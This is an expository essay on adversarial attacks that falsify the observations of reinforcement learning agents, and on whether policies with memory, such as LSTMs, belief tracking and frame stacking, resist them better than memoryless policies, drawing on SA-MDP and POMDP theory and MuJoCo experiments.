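# Why policies with memory can resist false observations better than memoryless ones

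## Agents, memory and attacks on observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent might control a robot, a car or a character in a video game. At each moment it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and a rule called its policy turns that observation into an action. In an observation attack, someone alters the observation before it reaches the agent, without changing the world. A small alteration can make a capable walking robot fall over. Some researchers hold that an agent which remembers what it has seen and done resists such attacks better than one that reacts only to the latest observation, but this has been hard to settle.

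### When the current state is enough

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward function R(s, a), transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

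r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the run continues for another step.

The word "Markov" means that the present state and action fix the odds of what comes next, so that earlier states add nothing to the prediction. This is why an agent that sees the true state needs no memory. The best action depends on what can still happen, and what can still happen depends on s alone. Nor does the agent have any reason to change its rule as time passes, because with discounting it always has the same expected time left. Ronald Howard proved, as Kaelbling and colleagues recount, that a single fixed rule from states to actions is optimal from every starting state at once. The value V(s) of following that rule from state s satisfies

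V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The past appears nowhere in the equation. A policy that chooses its action from the current observation alone is called memoryless (many papers say "Markovian" or "stationary"), and in an MDP the best memoryless policy is the best policy of any kind.

### An attacker between the world and the agent

All of that assumes the agent sees s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, dropped the assumption and defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It is an MDP plus a perturbation set B(s), which contains the observations an attacker may show when the true state is s. One step runs as follows:

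1. The world is in state s, and the attacker sees s.
2. The attacker picks a reported state ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent sees only ŝ and chooses an action a.
4. The agent earns R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities p(· | s, a).

The reward and the transition in the last step both depend on the true state, so a false observation does harm only by changing the agent's action. The attacker tries to minimize the agent's return.

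An SA-MDP is the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), and an attacker is a function ν whose output ν(s) lies in B(s). V(s; π, ν) is the expected return of a policy π that starts in s and faces the attacker ν. A policy's guaranteed value against a class of attackers is the minimum of V(s; π, ν) over that class. In the 2020 definition, ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time, which fits most attacks that researchers had built by then. Also allowing attackers with memory can lower this minimum but cannot raise it.

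An attacker who could report anything at all would make the problem trivial, so B(s) is normally small. The usual choice is a box of half-width ε around the true state:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

The attacker may change each number in the observation by at most ε, an error that an imperfect sensor might also produce. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. The limit applies to each number separately, so if the observation has a hundred coordinates, the attacker may shift all hundred at every step, in whatever combination does the most damage.

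In a toy problem with three states from the same paper, the attacker reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy that is optimal under true observations then picks the wrong action in every state and earns nothing. A random policy still collects some reward because it does not depend on the reports. So the best policy for an MDP can earn nothing in the SA-MDP built on it.

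"Robust reinforcement learning" also refers to a different problem, the robust MDP, in which the agent sees the true state and the adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set. This can model changes such as a heavier leg or a more slippery floor. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, warn against confusing the two problems. Everything below concerns false observations with unchanged dynamics.

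### Memory and belief

A history-dependent policy chooses its action from the whole record

ŝ₀, a₀, ŝ₁, a₁, …, ŝₜ,

that is, from every report so far and every action the agent itself has taken. The record contains no true states. It contains no rewards either, which would leak information about the true state if the agent could see them while acting. A memoryless policy is the special case that ignores everything except ŝₜ. It follows at once that, from a given start and against a given class of attackers, the best history-dependent policy guarantees at least as much as the best memoryless one. What remains open is how big the gap is, and whether training actually finds a policy that exploits it.

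The theory of acting with memory is older than the theory of attacks. It rests on the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation o instead of the state, with fixed probabilities O(o | s). Kaelbling and colleagues picture a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A memoryless robot must behave the same way in every spot with the same appearance. A robot with memory can instead maintain a belief, meaning a probability distribution b over the true states given its history. After action a and observation o it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

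b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum now runs over the previous states s. In words, the robot predicts where its action has probably taken it and then reweights the prediction by how well each place explains what it observes.

Their worked example has four cells in a row, with a goal in the third and three others that look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into an end wall stays put. The robot starts out giving each of the three non-goal cells probability 1/3. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief in cells 1, 2 and 4 becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east with no goal in sight, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot sees the same blank cell both times, so neither observation alone can distinguish the three candidates. It narrows them down by combining the observations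 with its knowledge of its own actions. In a POMDP, the correct belief also contains everything useful in the history, so an agent that holds it gains nothing more from remembering the details.

An attacked agent cannot simply use this method, because the update requires O(o | s), the probability of observing o in state s. In an SA-MDP, the attacker determines that probability, and the agent does not know the attacker's rule. The problem becomes an ordinary POMDP only once that rule is fixed.

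### How a recurrent network remembers

Computing exact beliefs is infeasible for a robot with many continuous joint angles, even without an attacker. Researchers therefore train a recurrent policy, a neural network that carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Training determines what the vector stores. A feedforward policy has no such vector, and result tables usually label it MLP, for multilayer perceptron.

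The most common recurrent design here is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It keeps a cell state c for longer storage alongside the hidden state h. At each step the network combines the new observation with the previous hidden state and computes a candidate g, the new content it might store. From the same inputs it computes three "gates", which, as *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) sets out, are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f controls how much old content survives, the input gate i how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o how much of the cell state reaches the hidden state:

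cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

The multiplications are done coordinate by coordinate, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A last layer turns hₜ into an action. The forget gate mostly determines how long the network remembers. A coordinate whose forget gate stays at 0.99 still holds about 37% of its old content after 100 steps, while at 0.9 practically nothing is left. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a well-trained LSTM can hold information over several hundred steps.

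The training method is backpropagation through time, which lays out one copy of the network for each time step, all with the same weights, and works backwards through the copies to compute how much each weight contributed to the final error. Weights that helped store a useful fact early on can therefore get credit for a good action many steps later. Zhang and colleagues in 2021 ran this over at most 100 steps, but an episode of their walking tasks can last 1,000, so their agents got no direct training signal for remembering anything for more than 100 steps. They used a single layer of 64 LSTM units. The input layer they describe takes in only the reported state, so the network would have to reconstruct its past actions from its hidden state, which is a weaker memory than the full history in the definition.

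### The usual tests, and the first attacks

Most of the experiments use simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* collection, part of an open library of test tasks, has eleven of them, and four recur in this literature:

- Hopper is a one-legged figure in two dimensions that earns reward for hopping forward, and its observation has 11 numbers.
- Walker2d is a two-legged walker in two dimensions with 17 observed numbers.
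- HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner, also with 17, that loses reward when it moves backward.
- Ant is a four-legged robot in three dimensions, with 111 observed numbers in the 2021 experiments.

Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two. The observations include velocities as well as positions, so a single true observation is close to a full MDP state, and an agent that isn't under attack should have little use for memory on these tasks. If recurrent policies do better only under attack, the attack is therefore the likely reason.

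The agents nearly always learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting data with the current policy and updating the policy several times on that data. Its "clipped" objective removes the incentive to move any action's probability far from its old value during these updates. PPO also works for recurrent policies if the objective uses the history in place of the state.

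Attacks of this kind on neural policies date from 2017. In February, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took trained policies for four Atari games and shifted the input pixels in the direction that most reduced the weight the network gave its top-ranked action. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is stored at ordinary 8-bit precision. The networks were feedforward but took the last four frames of the game as input, so a very short memory evidently did not protect them. In May, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) also found that very small perturbations easily fool such policies.

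### Three views of the problem

Neural networks are sensitive to tiny changes of input, but Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that this only partly explains why agents fail when their observations are falsified. They computed an optimal policy for a small grid world and stored it as a table, with no neural network. An attacker who reported a neighbouring cell in place of the true one could still drive the agent into a trap repeatedly. An agent can therefore fail because its network responds wrongly to a slightly altered input, or because its policy relies on reports that it shouldn't. Researchers disagree about which failure matters more in practice and what to do about it.

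On one view, memory helps a policy resist false observations. The attack hides the true state, and an agent that cannot see the true state needs its history. A policy that can compare the latest observation with earlier ones and with its own actions should therefore be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues proposed recurrent policies in 2021 for roughly this reason.

A rival view is that robustness depends mainly on the network. If a policy's action barely changes anywhere within B(s), the attacker gains little, whether or not the agent has memory. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2020, which supports training policies to be smooth. In the 2020 experiments, exposing agents to attacks during training did not reliably make them robust, though the 2021 paper returned to that idea with stronger attackers. The two papers share their lead authors, who treat memory and smoothness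 as compatible, so the dispute is mostly about how much each contributes.

The last view objects to relying on memory because the attacker can use history too. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) accept that an agent may gain by exploiting patterns in past observations, but they treat the contest as a game in which the attacker adapts in return. They also prove that in some SA-MDPs no history-dependent policy is best from every starting state, so memory does not restore the guarantee that Howard's theorem gives an agent who sees the true state.

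## The case for memory: an attack hides the true state

Suppose an attacker follows a fixed rule ν(ŝ | s) throughout the run, which gives the probability of reporting ŝ when the true state is s. Apart from chance, the report depends only on the current state. To the agent, this attacker is equivalent to a bad sensor, because both turn the true state into a reading with fixed probabilities. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s how an agent should act on such readings.

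### A fixed attacker is a bad sensor

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a lemma in 2021. Take an SA-MDP and a fixed, memoryless attacker ν. Then there is a POMDP whose optimal policy is also the agent's best policy against ν. The POMDP keeps the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of the SA-MDP. Its observations are all the reports that ν ever gives, and its observation probabilities are

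O(o | s) = ν(o | s).

The proof is short. Let b₀ be the distribution of the starting state and hₜ the agent's record up to step t. The probability of any particular run in the SA-MDP is

b₀(s₀) · ν(ŝ₀ | s₀) · π(a₀ | h₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · ν(ŝ₁ | s₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · …

Replacing each ν in the product with O gives the probability of the same run in the POMDP. The rewards also match, since they depend only on true states and actions. So every policy, with or without memory, has the same expected return in both problems, and the same policy is best in both.

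Russo and Proutiere made the same point two years earlier in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019). Their attacker is a function χ that assigns one report to each state, so the probability of a report s̄ in state s is 1 if χ(s) = s̄ and 0 otherwise. They mention in passing that a randomised attack would give a distribution over reports, as in the general case of the lemma. From this they inferred that learning algorithms designed for POMDPs should produce policies that are harder to attack.

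### Belief against a known attacker

An attacked agent could not use the belief update before, because it lacked the probability of each report in each state. A fixed ν supplies exactly that, and with ν in the place of O the update reads

b′(s′) = ν(ŝ | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(ŝ | a, b),

where the denominator is the total of the numerator over all s′.

The update can locate the agent even when some reports are false. Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right, and an attacker can shift the reported cell by at most one. The attacker reports cell 3 whenever the agent is in cell 2, 3 or 4, and reports cells 1 and 5 truthfully. An agent with no idea where it is reads "3" and gives cells 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 1/3 each. It steps right, and its moves always succeed, so it is now in cell 3, 4 or 5. A second "3" rules out cell 5 and leaves a probability of 1/2 each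 for cells 3 and 4. After another step right and a third "3", it can only be in cell 4. The agent knows exactly where it is, although two of the three reports were false. A memoryless policy would have to treat cells 2, 3 and 4 alike because the report is the same in each.

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) describes how an agent can treat its belief as the state and solve an MDP over beliefs. Against a fixed attacker, Howard's guarantee then applies to beliefs, so one rule from beliefs to actions is best from every starting belief. But the same report can leave an agent with very different beliefs, depending on what came before. If the best action differs between those beliefs, the best policy has to use the history.

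### What a memoryless policy can lose

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives the standard example of how much reward an agent can lose by having no memory. The example has two states, which give the agent the same observation, and two actions. In state 1, action A moves the agent to state 2 for a reward of R, while action B leaves it in state 1 for a reward of −R. In state 2, action B moves the agent to state 1 for a reward of R, while action A leaves it in state 2 for a reward of −R.

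This works equally well as an example of an attack. Let the perturbation sets of both states contain the report "1", and let the attacker always report "1". By the lemma, the agent then faces exactly the problem that Singh and colleagues analysed. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, their formulas give these returns:

| Policy | Formula | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the true state and acts optimally | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
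| Always takes the same action | R − γR/(1 − γ) at best | −8 at best |
| Flips a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between A and B | γR/(1 − γ) − R at worst | 8 at worst |

If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, no other memoryless mixture of A and B does better than the coin flip. The alternating policy doesn't use the reports and needs to remember only its own last action. It loses at most one step's worth of reward before its actions match the states. The gap between 0 and 8 grows in proportion to R, so in general it has no upper limit.

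Russo and Proutiere cite Singh and colleagues for the claim that deterministic memoryless policies are inadequate under partial observability, and Singh and colleagues did prove this. But they went on to recommend memoryless policies that randomise. They objected that methods which estimate the hidden state rest on strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of states in advance, and can need a great deal of computation and data. *Learning Policies with External Memory* also notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems. The two-state example therefore shows that a lack of memory can ruin a policy's performance, but not how much it would harm, say, a walking robot whose joint readings are off by a few hundredths.

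### A gridworld with no neural network

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in their small grid world, where the policy is a table and the attacker may replace the reported cell with one of its four neighbours. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and a reward of -1 for each encounter with a trap. They computed the table by policy iteration, an exact method for small MDPs, and an agent following it reaches the target when there is no attacker.

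Zhang and colleagues then computed the strongest attack on this table. Because the table never changes, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which the state is the agent's true cell, the action is the observation the attacker reports, and the reward is the negative of the agent's. This attack keeps the agent hitting traps forever, and they put the agent's reward at minus infinity. That must be the undiscounted total, because with their discount factor of 0.9, even a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to only −10.

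Next they held this attacker fixed, which by the lemma leaves a POMDP, and ran the solver SARSOP on it. The solver produced a finite-state controller with eight states. Each state prescribes an action, and the next report determines which state follows. Everything the controller retains about the past fits into three bits, yet the agent earned close to the full reward while the same attacker kept falsifying its position.

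However, the demonstration changes two things at once. The table was built on the assumption that every report is true, while the solver was given the attacker's rule and could also use memory. Knowing the rule can be enough by itself. For the three-state problem in the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed that the attack cuts the value of the optimal policy from 100 to 0, while acting at random yields 50. But the best action is the same in states 2 and 3, so an agent that knows the attacker's rule can read "2" as "state 1" and "1" as "state 2 or 3", choose correctly every time, and recover the full 100 without memory.

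It would be useful to know how well the best memoryless policy does against the gridworld's attacker, since only the difference between that policy and the controller is a benefit of memory. I expect some difference, because an attacker who anticipates an informed agent has no reason to choose a rule that the agent can invert. The damaging rules give the same report in states where the agent needs different actions, as in the two-state example, so a memoryless agent that knows the rule still can't tell which of those states it is in.

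### Weakness in the policy and weakness in the network

Zhang and colleagues used the gridworld mainly to separate the vulnerability of a function approximator from the intrinsic weakness of a policy. A function approximator, in practice a neural network, replaces a complete table of states. An agent that plays Pong from images, for example, must extract the ball's position and velocity from the pixels, and faint noise can make its network extract them wrongly. A more robust network would help prevent such errors.

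In the gridworld, the agent has nothing to extract from its observation. It looks up the reported cell in its table and takes the action that would be correct in that cell, but it is in a different cell, so the action leads it into the trap. Storing or computing this policy better would not help, so the fault lies in the policy itself.

The policy's action can change completely from one cell to the next, and smoothing it enough to make it immune to one-cell shifts would leave the agent unable to navigate. An immune policy behaves the same under attack as it does without one, so it must choose the same way in any two neighbouring cells. Because a chain of neighbours connects every cell to every other, it must then choose the same way everywhere. Acting at random in the three-state problem is immune for this reason, but it loses half the return. Smoothness helps more in continuous tasks, where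 the action can change slightly with each small change of state.

The share of an agent's weakness that is intrinsic probably varies a lot between tasks. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues think the network is the more likely source of weakness. Their argument for memory is strongest when the same observation could come from true states that require different actions, because even an agent that interprets the observation perfectly then lacks the information to choose the right action.

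### Why allowing memory cannot lower the guarantee

So far the agent has faced one known attacker. Against a whole class of attackers, memory still cannot lower the best guaranteed value, because the memoryless policies are a subset of the history-dependent ones. In symbols, let M be the set of memoryless policies, H the set of history-dependent policies and N any fixed class of attackers. For a given starting distribution b,

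max over π in H of [ min over ν in N of V(b; π, ν) ] ≥ max over π in M of [ min over ν in N of V(b; π, ν) ].

The inequality doesn't establish when memory gives a strict advantage. Its two sides are equal if the attacker can only tell the truth, by Howard's theorem, but they differ widely if N contains just the attacker from the two-state example. The inequality also requires the same N on both sides, so it doesn't cover a contest in which the attacker gains new powers whenever the agent does.

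If the attacker ν comes from a fixed class and the agent has a probability for each member, the agent can treat the pair (s, ν) as the hidden state, where ν never changes, and the problem is again a POMDP. As reports come in, the agent learns about both the attacker's habits and its own position. A memoryless policy can learn neither, however long it runs, because it keeps no record of past reports. This is perhaps the most attractive form of the case for memory, since the agent does not need to know ν in advance.

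### From the best policy to a trained one

The lemma applies only to an attacker who does not react when the agent changes its policy. In their 2021 conference slides for *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, Russo and Proutiere wrote that any attack induces a partially observable model. Zhang and colleagues had written in 2020 that a POMDP cannot capture the worst case. These statements are compatible. Each fixed attacker gives the agent a POMDP, but which attacker is worst depends on the agent's policy, so an agent that changes its policy may also change the POMDP it needs to solve. For example, the eight-state controller is a response to an attacker who had optimised against the old table. An attacker who optimised against the controller might do much more damage, and the near-perfect reward in the gridworld is no evidence either way.

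Training matters too, because the lemma is about the best policy against ν, and an agent can look for that policy only by training against ν or something similar. Zhang and colleagues accordingly trained their recurrent agents together with an attacker. Russo and Proutiere took the riskier approach of training recurrent agents without any attack, hoping to get features that weren't tailored to one particular attacker. They cited earlier evidence that recurrent controllers tolerate missing information even after training with the full state. Their approach may work, but the lemma doesn't support it. An agent that sees the true state throughout training gains nothing from a belief, so its rewards don't train the network to form one.

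An agent facing a fixed and known attacker has a POMDP to solve. According to Spaan, computing an optimal POMDP policy is typically feasible only for small problems, even when the agent has a complete model of the world. Uncertainty about the attacker makes the problem much harder. On the 6 × 6 grid that Russo and Proutiere used to compare attacks, an attacker that reports either the true cell or a neighbour has about 5 × 10²² deterministic rules to choose from, and an agent that tracked all of them would need a probability for each. When Kaplowitz and colleagues solved the full game between agent and attacker to a guaranteed precision, every two extra time steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30.

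Some of this difficulty applies to memoryless policies too. *Learning Policies with External Memory* recounts Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy in a POMDP is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. In practice, both searches are imperfect, and the subset argument doesn't establish which one will find the better policy.

Zhang and colleagues gave up on exact solutions for their robots and trained an LSTM by a recurrent version of policy gradient. In its basic form, the agent plays N episodes and then adjusts the network's weights θ in the direction

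(1/N) Σ Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) rₜ,

where the sums run over episodes and time steps, rₜ is the reward at step t, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Each term makes the action aₜ more likely after the history hₜ, in proportion to the reward that came with it. Nowhere does the method compute a belief. If the LSTM comes to store something like one, that is because doing so happened to raise the reward during training.

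A search of this kind improves on its current policy and can stall far from the best one. The best recurrent policy of a given size might also fall short of the best history-dependent policy, because it has to summarize the whole history in a few dozen numbers. A trained LSTM can therefore do worse under attack than a trained feedforward network, even though the best policy with memory can't do worse than the best policy without it. An LSTM is also a function approximator, so an attacker who finds an input that causes an error in its output can exploit that error just as in a feedforward network, even if memory has improved the policy in other ways.

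## How past observations and actions expose or average out false readings

An agent rarely knows the attacker's rule, so it cannot compute the exact belief described in the last section. It may still know how far a reading can be from the truth. With that limit alone, the agent can use its record of past observations and actions to rule out states that conflict with it, or to average many readings so that their errors partly cancel. Both methods work best when the errors change over time, but an attacker can choose errors that stay the same.

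### Ruling out impossible states

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of numbered cells. The attacker may report the true cell or either neighbour, and every move to the right succeeds. The agent starts in cell 5 and moves right twice, while the attacker reports 5, 5 and 8. After each report, the agent keeps only the cells that fit both the report and its own last move:

| True cell | Report | Cells that fit the report | Cells the last move could reach | Candidates |
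|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | any | 4, 5, 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 6, 7 | 7 |

The agent ends up certain of its position even though two of the three reports were false. To do this, it needs to know only the one-cell limit, whereas in the earlier corridor it needed to know the attacker's rule.

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the general procedure. Let Mₜ be the set of candidates at step t. It starts as B(ŝ₀), the states close enough to the first report, and then

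Mₜ₊₁ = { s′ : p(s′ | s, aₜ) > 0 for some s in Mₜ } ∩ B(ŝₜ₊₁).

After each action, the agent keeps a set of the states that the action could have led to and that are close enough to the new report. The true state always stays in this set, provided the attacker respects its limit and the agent is right about which moves are possible. This holds whatever rule the attacker follows, even if the attacker has memory. If the set becomes empty, at least one of the two assumptions must be false.

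If the attacker reports 6, 7 and 8 on the same walk, the candidate cells are 5 to 7 after the first report, 6 to 8 after the second and 7 to 9 after the third. Each report is consistent with the previous one and with the agent's move, so the agent can't rule out any candidate. More reports with the same error wouldn't help, because they would be identical to true reports from a walk that began one cell further along.

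In this corridor, the number of candidates is 3 minus the difference between the largest and smallest errors so far. The reports 5, 5 and 8 have errors of 0, −1 and +1, a difference of 2, which leaves one candidate. The reports 6, 7 and 8 all have an error of +1, which leaves three. The agent therefore learns from changes in the error, regardless of the error's size.

### The part of the record that the attacker did not write

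Suppose instead that the agent starts in cell 4 and moves right twice, while the attacker reports 5 every time. An agent that remembered only the reports might think it was standing still in cell 4, 5 or 6. An agent that also remembers its moves narrows the candidates to cells 5 and 6 after the second report, and to cell 6, the correct cell, after the third.

The agent's own actions are the only part of its history that it can trust, because the attacker chose every report. False reports can influence which action the agent takes next, but they can't change which actions it has already taken.

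Actions can sometimes establish the agent's position even when the false reading is constant. If the corridor has ten cells and ends in a wall, nine moves to the right bring the agent to cell 10 from any starting point, whatever the attacker reports. This takes nine steps that the agent might have preferred to use for something else. The method depends on the wall, so no sequence of moves would work in an endless corridor.

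The agent learns less from its past actions when their effects are uncertain. If a move to the right can fail and leave the agent in place, three reports of 5 no longer exclude any of cells 4, 5 and 6, because the agent may not have moved at all. The set procedure also does not account for how likely a failure is, so a failure rate of one in a thousand weakens it as much as a rate of one in two.

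The recurrent agents that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 had to reconstruct their past actions from the hidden state. The hidden state determines the probability of each action, but during training the policy draws the action at random, so the network can infer which action was drawn only from its effect on later reports, which the attacker can alter. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) instead gave their networks the previous action as an input at every step. This seems better for detecting false reports, and it adds very little computation.

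For a robot with many joints, the exact set of candidates can't feasibly be computed. Sun and Zheng note that intersections of high-dimensional sets are particularly hard to compute, so in large problems they approximate the set with a separately trained network.

### Checking velocities against positions

A walking robot's observations contain a redundancy that memory can exploit. They include both the angles of the joints and the velocities at which those angles change. If q is an angle, v its velocity and Δt the time between steps, then approximately

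q(t+1) = q(t) + v(t) Δt.

Testing this equation requires angles from two different times, which a memoryless policy never has. A policy with memory can perform the test in principle, but the test is weaker than it looks.

Suppose the attacker can shift every number by up to 0.05 and the steps are 0.05 seconds apart. Two successive angles may be wrong in opposite directions, so their difference can be off by as much as 0.1. Dividing by Δt gives a velocity error of up to 2, while the reported velocity is off by at most 0.05. Over a single step, the maximum error in the velocity calculated from the angles is therefore forty times that of the reported velocity it is meant to check.

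A longer record makes false readings easier to detect. If the attacker overstates the velocity by 0.05 at every step, the reported velocities imply an extra movement of 0.0025 per step. The attacker can hide this by increasing the error in the angle by the same amount. But that error must stay between −0.05 and 0.05, so it can grow for at most 40 steps. After that, the reported angles and velocities contradict each other. The attacker therefore can't keep misreporting a velocity by a constant amount, but can do so with an angle because a constant error leaves the differences between angles unchanged.

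To notice the contradiction, the agent has to add up discrepancies of 0.0025 over two seconds, or 40 steps. Zhang and colleagues ran backpropagation through time over 100 steps, so their training could in principle have taught an LSTM to do this, but only if the check raised the agent's reward.

### Averaging and its failure on constant errors

Averaging needs no model of what the agent's actions do. A simple filter keeps one number h and mixes each new observation o into it:

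h(t) = 0.8 h(t−1) + 0.2 o(t)

The latest observation has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the next 0.128 and so on, and the weights add up to 1. A coordinate of an LSTM's cell state does nearly the same if its forget gate stays at 0.8 and its input gate at 0.2.

If the true quantity is constant and each reading has an independent error, uniform between −0.15 and 0.15, the standard deviation of a single reading is 0.15/√3, or about 0.087. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the filtered value is the variance of one reading times the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.04/(1 − 0.64) = 1/9. The filter therefore divides the standard deviation by 3, to about 0.029, the same reduction as a plain average of nine readings.

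If the attacker instead adds 0.15 every time, h is also wrong by 0.15 once the filter has settled, because the weights add up to 1. An error that alternates between +0.15 and −0.15 would shrink to about 0.017, so an attacker who knows that the agent averages will avoid alternating.

The filter also reacts late. The average age of the readings in h is four steps, so if the true quantity rises by 0.05 per step, h trails it by 0.2. That is more than the attacker could have added to a single reading. Changing the weights to 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce the independent noise further, to 0.014, but the lag would grow to 19 steps. An agent that can predict the effect of its actions can avoid much of this lag by averaging only the differences between its predictions and the readings, as a Kalman filter does, but it then relies on its model of the world again.

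The errors in real attacks are rarely independent. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an attack without memory produces the same perturbation whenever a state recurs. A robot that stands still then receives the same error at every step. A robot with a regular gait receives the same errors in every stride, so averaging over many strides won't remove them.

However, Zhang and colleagues included one attack in 2021 for which averaging should work well, namely uniform random noise. On Ant and HalfCheetah they allowed errors of up to 0.15, as in the filter example. For agents that had trained with ordinary PPO and no attacker, their figures give the following share of normal reward under this noise:

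| Task | Feedforward policy | LSTM policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 66% | 79% |
| Walker2d | 67% | 93% |
| Ant | 93% | 96% |
| HalfCheetah | 77% | 96% |

The LSTM policies kept a larger share on all four tasks, as expected if they average out errors. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the same LSTM policies, with the same limit on error size, the rewards on Ant and HalfCheetah fell below zero. This pattern fits a policy that averages out random errors but has no defence against errors chosen by an attacker.

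This evidence is weak, though. Rewards varied a lot between episodes, and each figure describes a single agent. The LSTM policy for Walker2d also earned much less than the feedforward one to begin with, so its reward had less room to fall. And a network can tolerate noise for reasons unrelated to memory, for instance because its action depends only weakly on each reading.

### A few recent frames or a hidden state

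Frame stacking gives a policy memory without a recurrent network, by feeding the last k observations together into a feedforward network. According to *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents for Atari games popularized the method. They received the last four frames because a single frame doesn't show how fast an object is moving.

A stack of frames lets a policy both check and average readings, but only those in the stack. A plain average of nine frames cuts independent noise to a third and lags by four steps, as the filter above does. But for Ant, nine frames make 999 input numbers, while the filter stores one number for each of the 111 readings. The velocity check would need about forty frames. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) gives this growth in input size as the reason stacking cannot learn long-term dependencies.

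Stacking also discards the oldest observation at each step, however useful it is. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) criticises this with the example of a maze in which a clue at the start tells the agent which way to turn at the end of a corridor of length L. The agent needs a stack of L + 2 frames to keep the clue. Discarding old observations on a fixed schedule is an advantage under attack, because a false report leaves a four-frame stack after four steps, while a recurrent network may carry its effects for much longer.

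Recurrent networks have usually done better than frame stacking in direct comparisons. Morad and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 15 tasks that hide part of the state, and scored them on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents without memory averaged 0.067, agents with frame stacking 0.190 and LSTM agents 0.255. Agents with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, scored highest at 0.349. Several of the tasks required agents to combine many noisy observations, but the averages also include card games and mazes. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) compared the two kinds of memory on two simulated humanoid robots. With the stack length tuned to eight frames, the stacked policy finished well below all the recurrent ones on one of the robots.

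On simpler tasks, a short memory is enough. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), an agent balancing a pole on a cart failed with one frame but succeeded with 2, 4, 6 or 12, and using more than two brought little further improvement. Recurrence also helps more when observations leave out more of the state. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) found only a small difference between recurrent and memoryless agents when they observed the full state, but a much larger one when their observations were incomplete and noisy.

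An agent may fail to use the right information even when its memory contains it. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), PPO agents received 32 frames, which was enough to estimate the hidden part of the state, yet they did no better than agents that saw only the latest frame. The benefit of stacking frames also depended on the implementation. None of these comparisons involved an attacker, so they show how well each kind of memory handles missing information and random noise, but not deliberate errors.

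### What recurrent networks actually store

To find out what recurrent networks remember, Lambrechts and colleagues examined networks that estimate the value of each action. On problems where they could compute or approximate the correct belief, they measured how many bits of information about it the hidden state contains. In a maze with 102 possible states, knowing the state exactly takes about 6.7 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. The LSTM stored clearly less than most of the other designs and also earned less reward.

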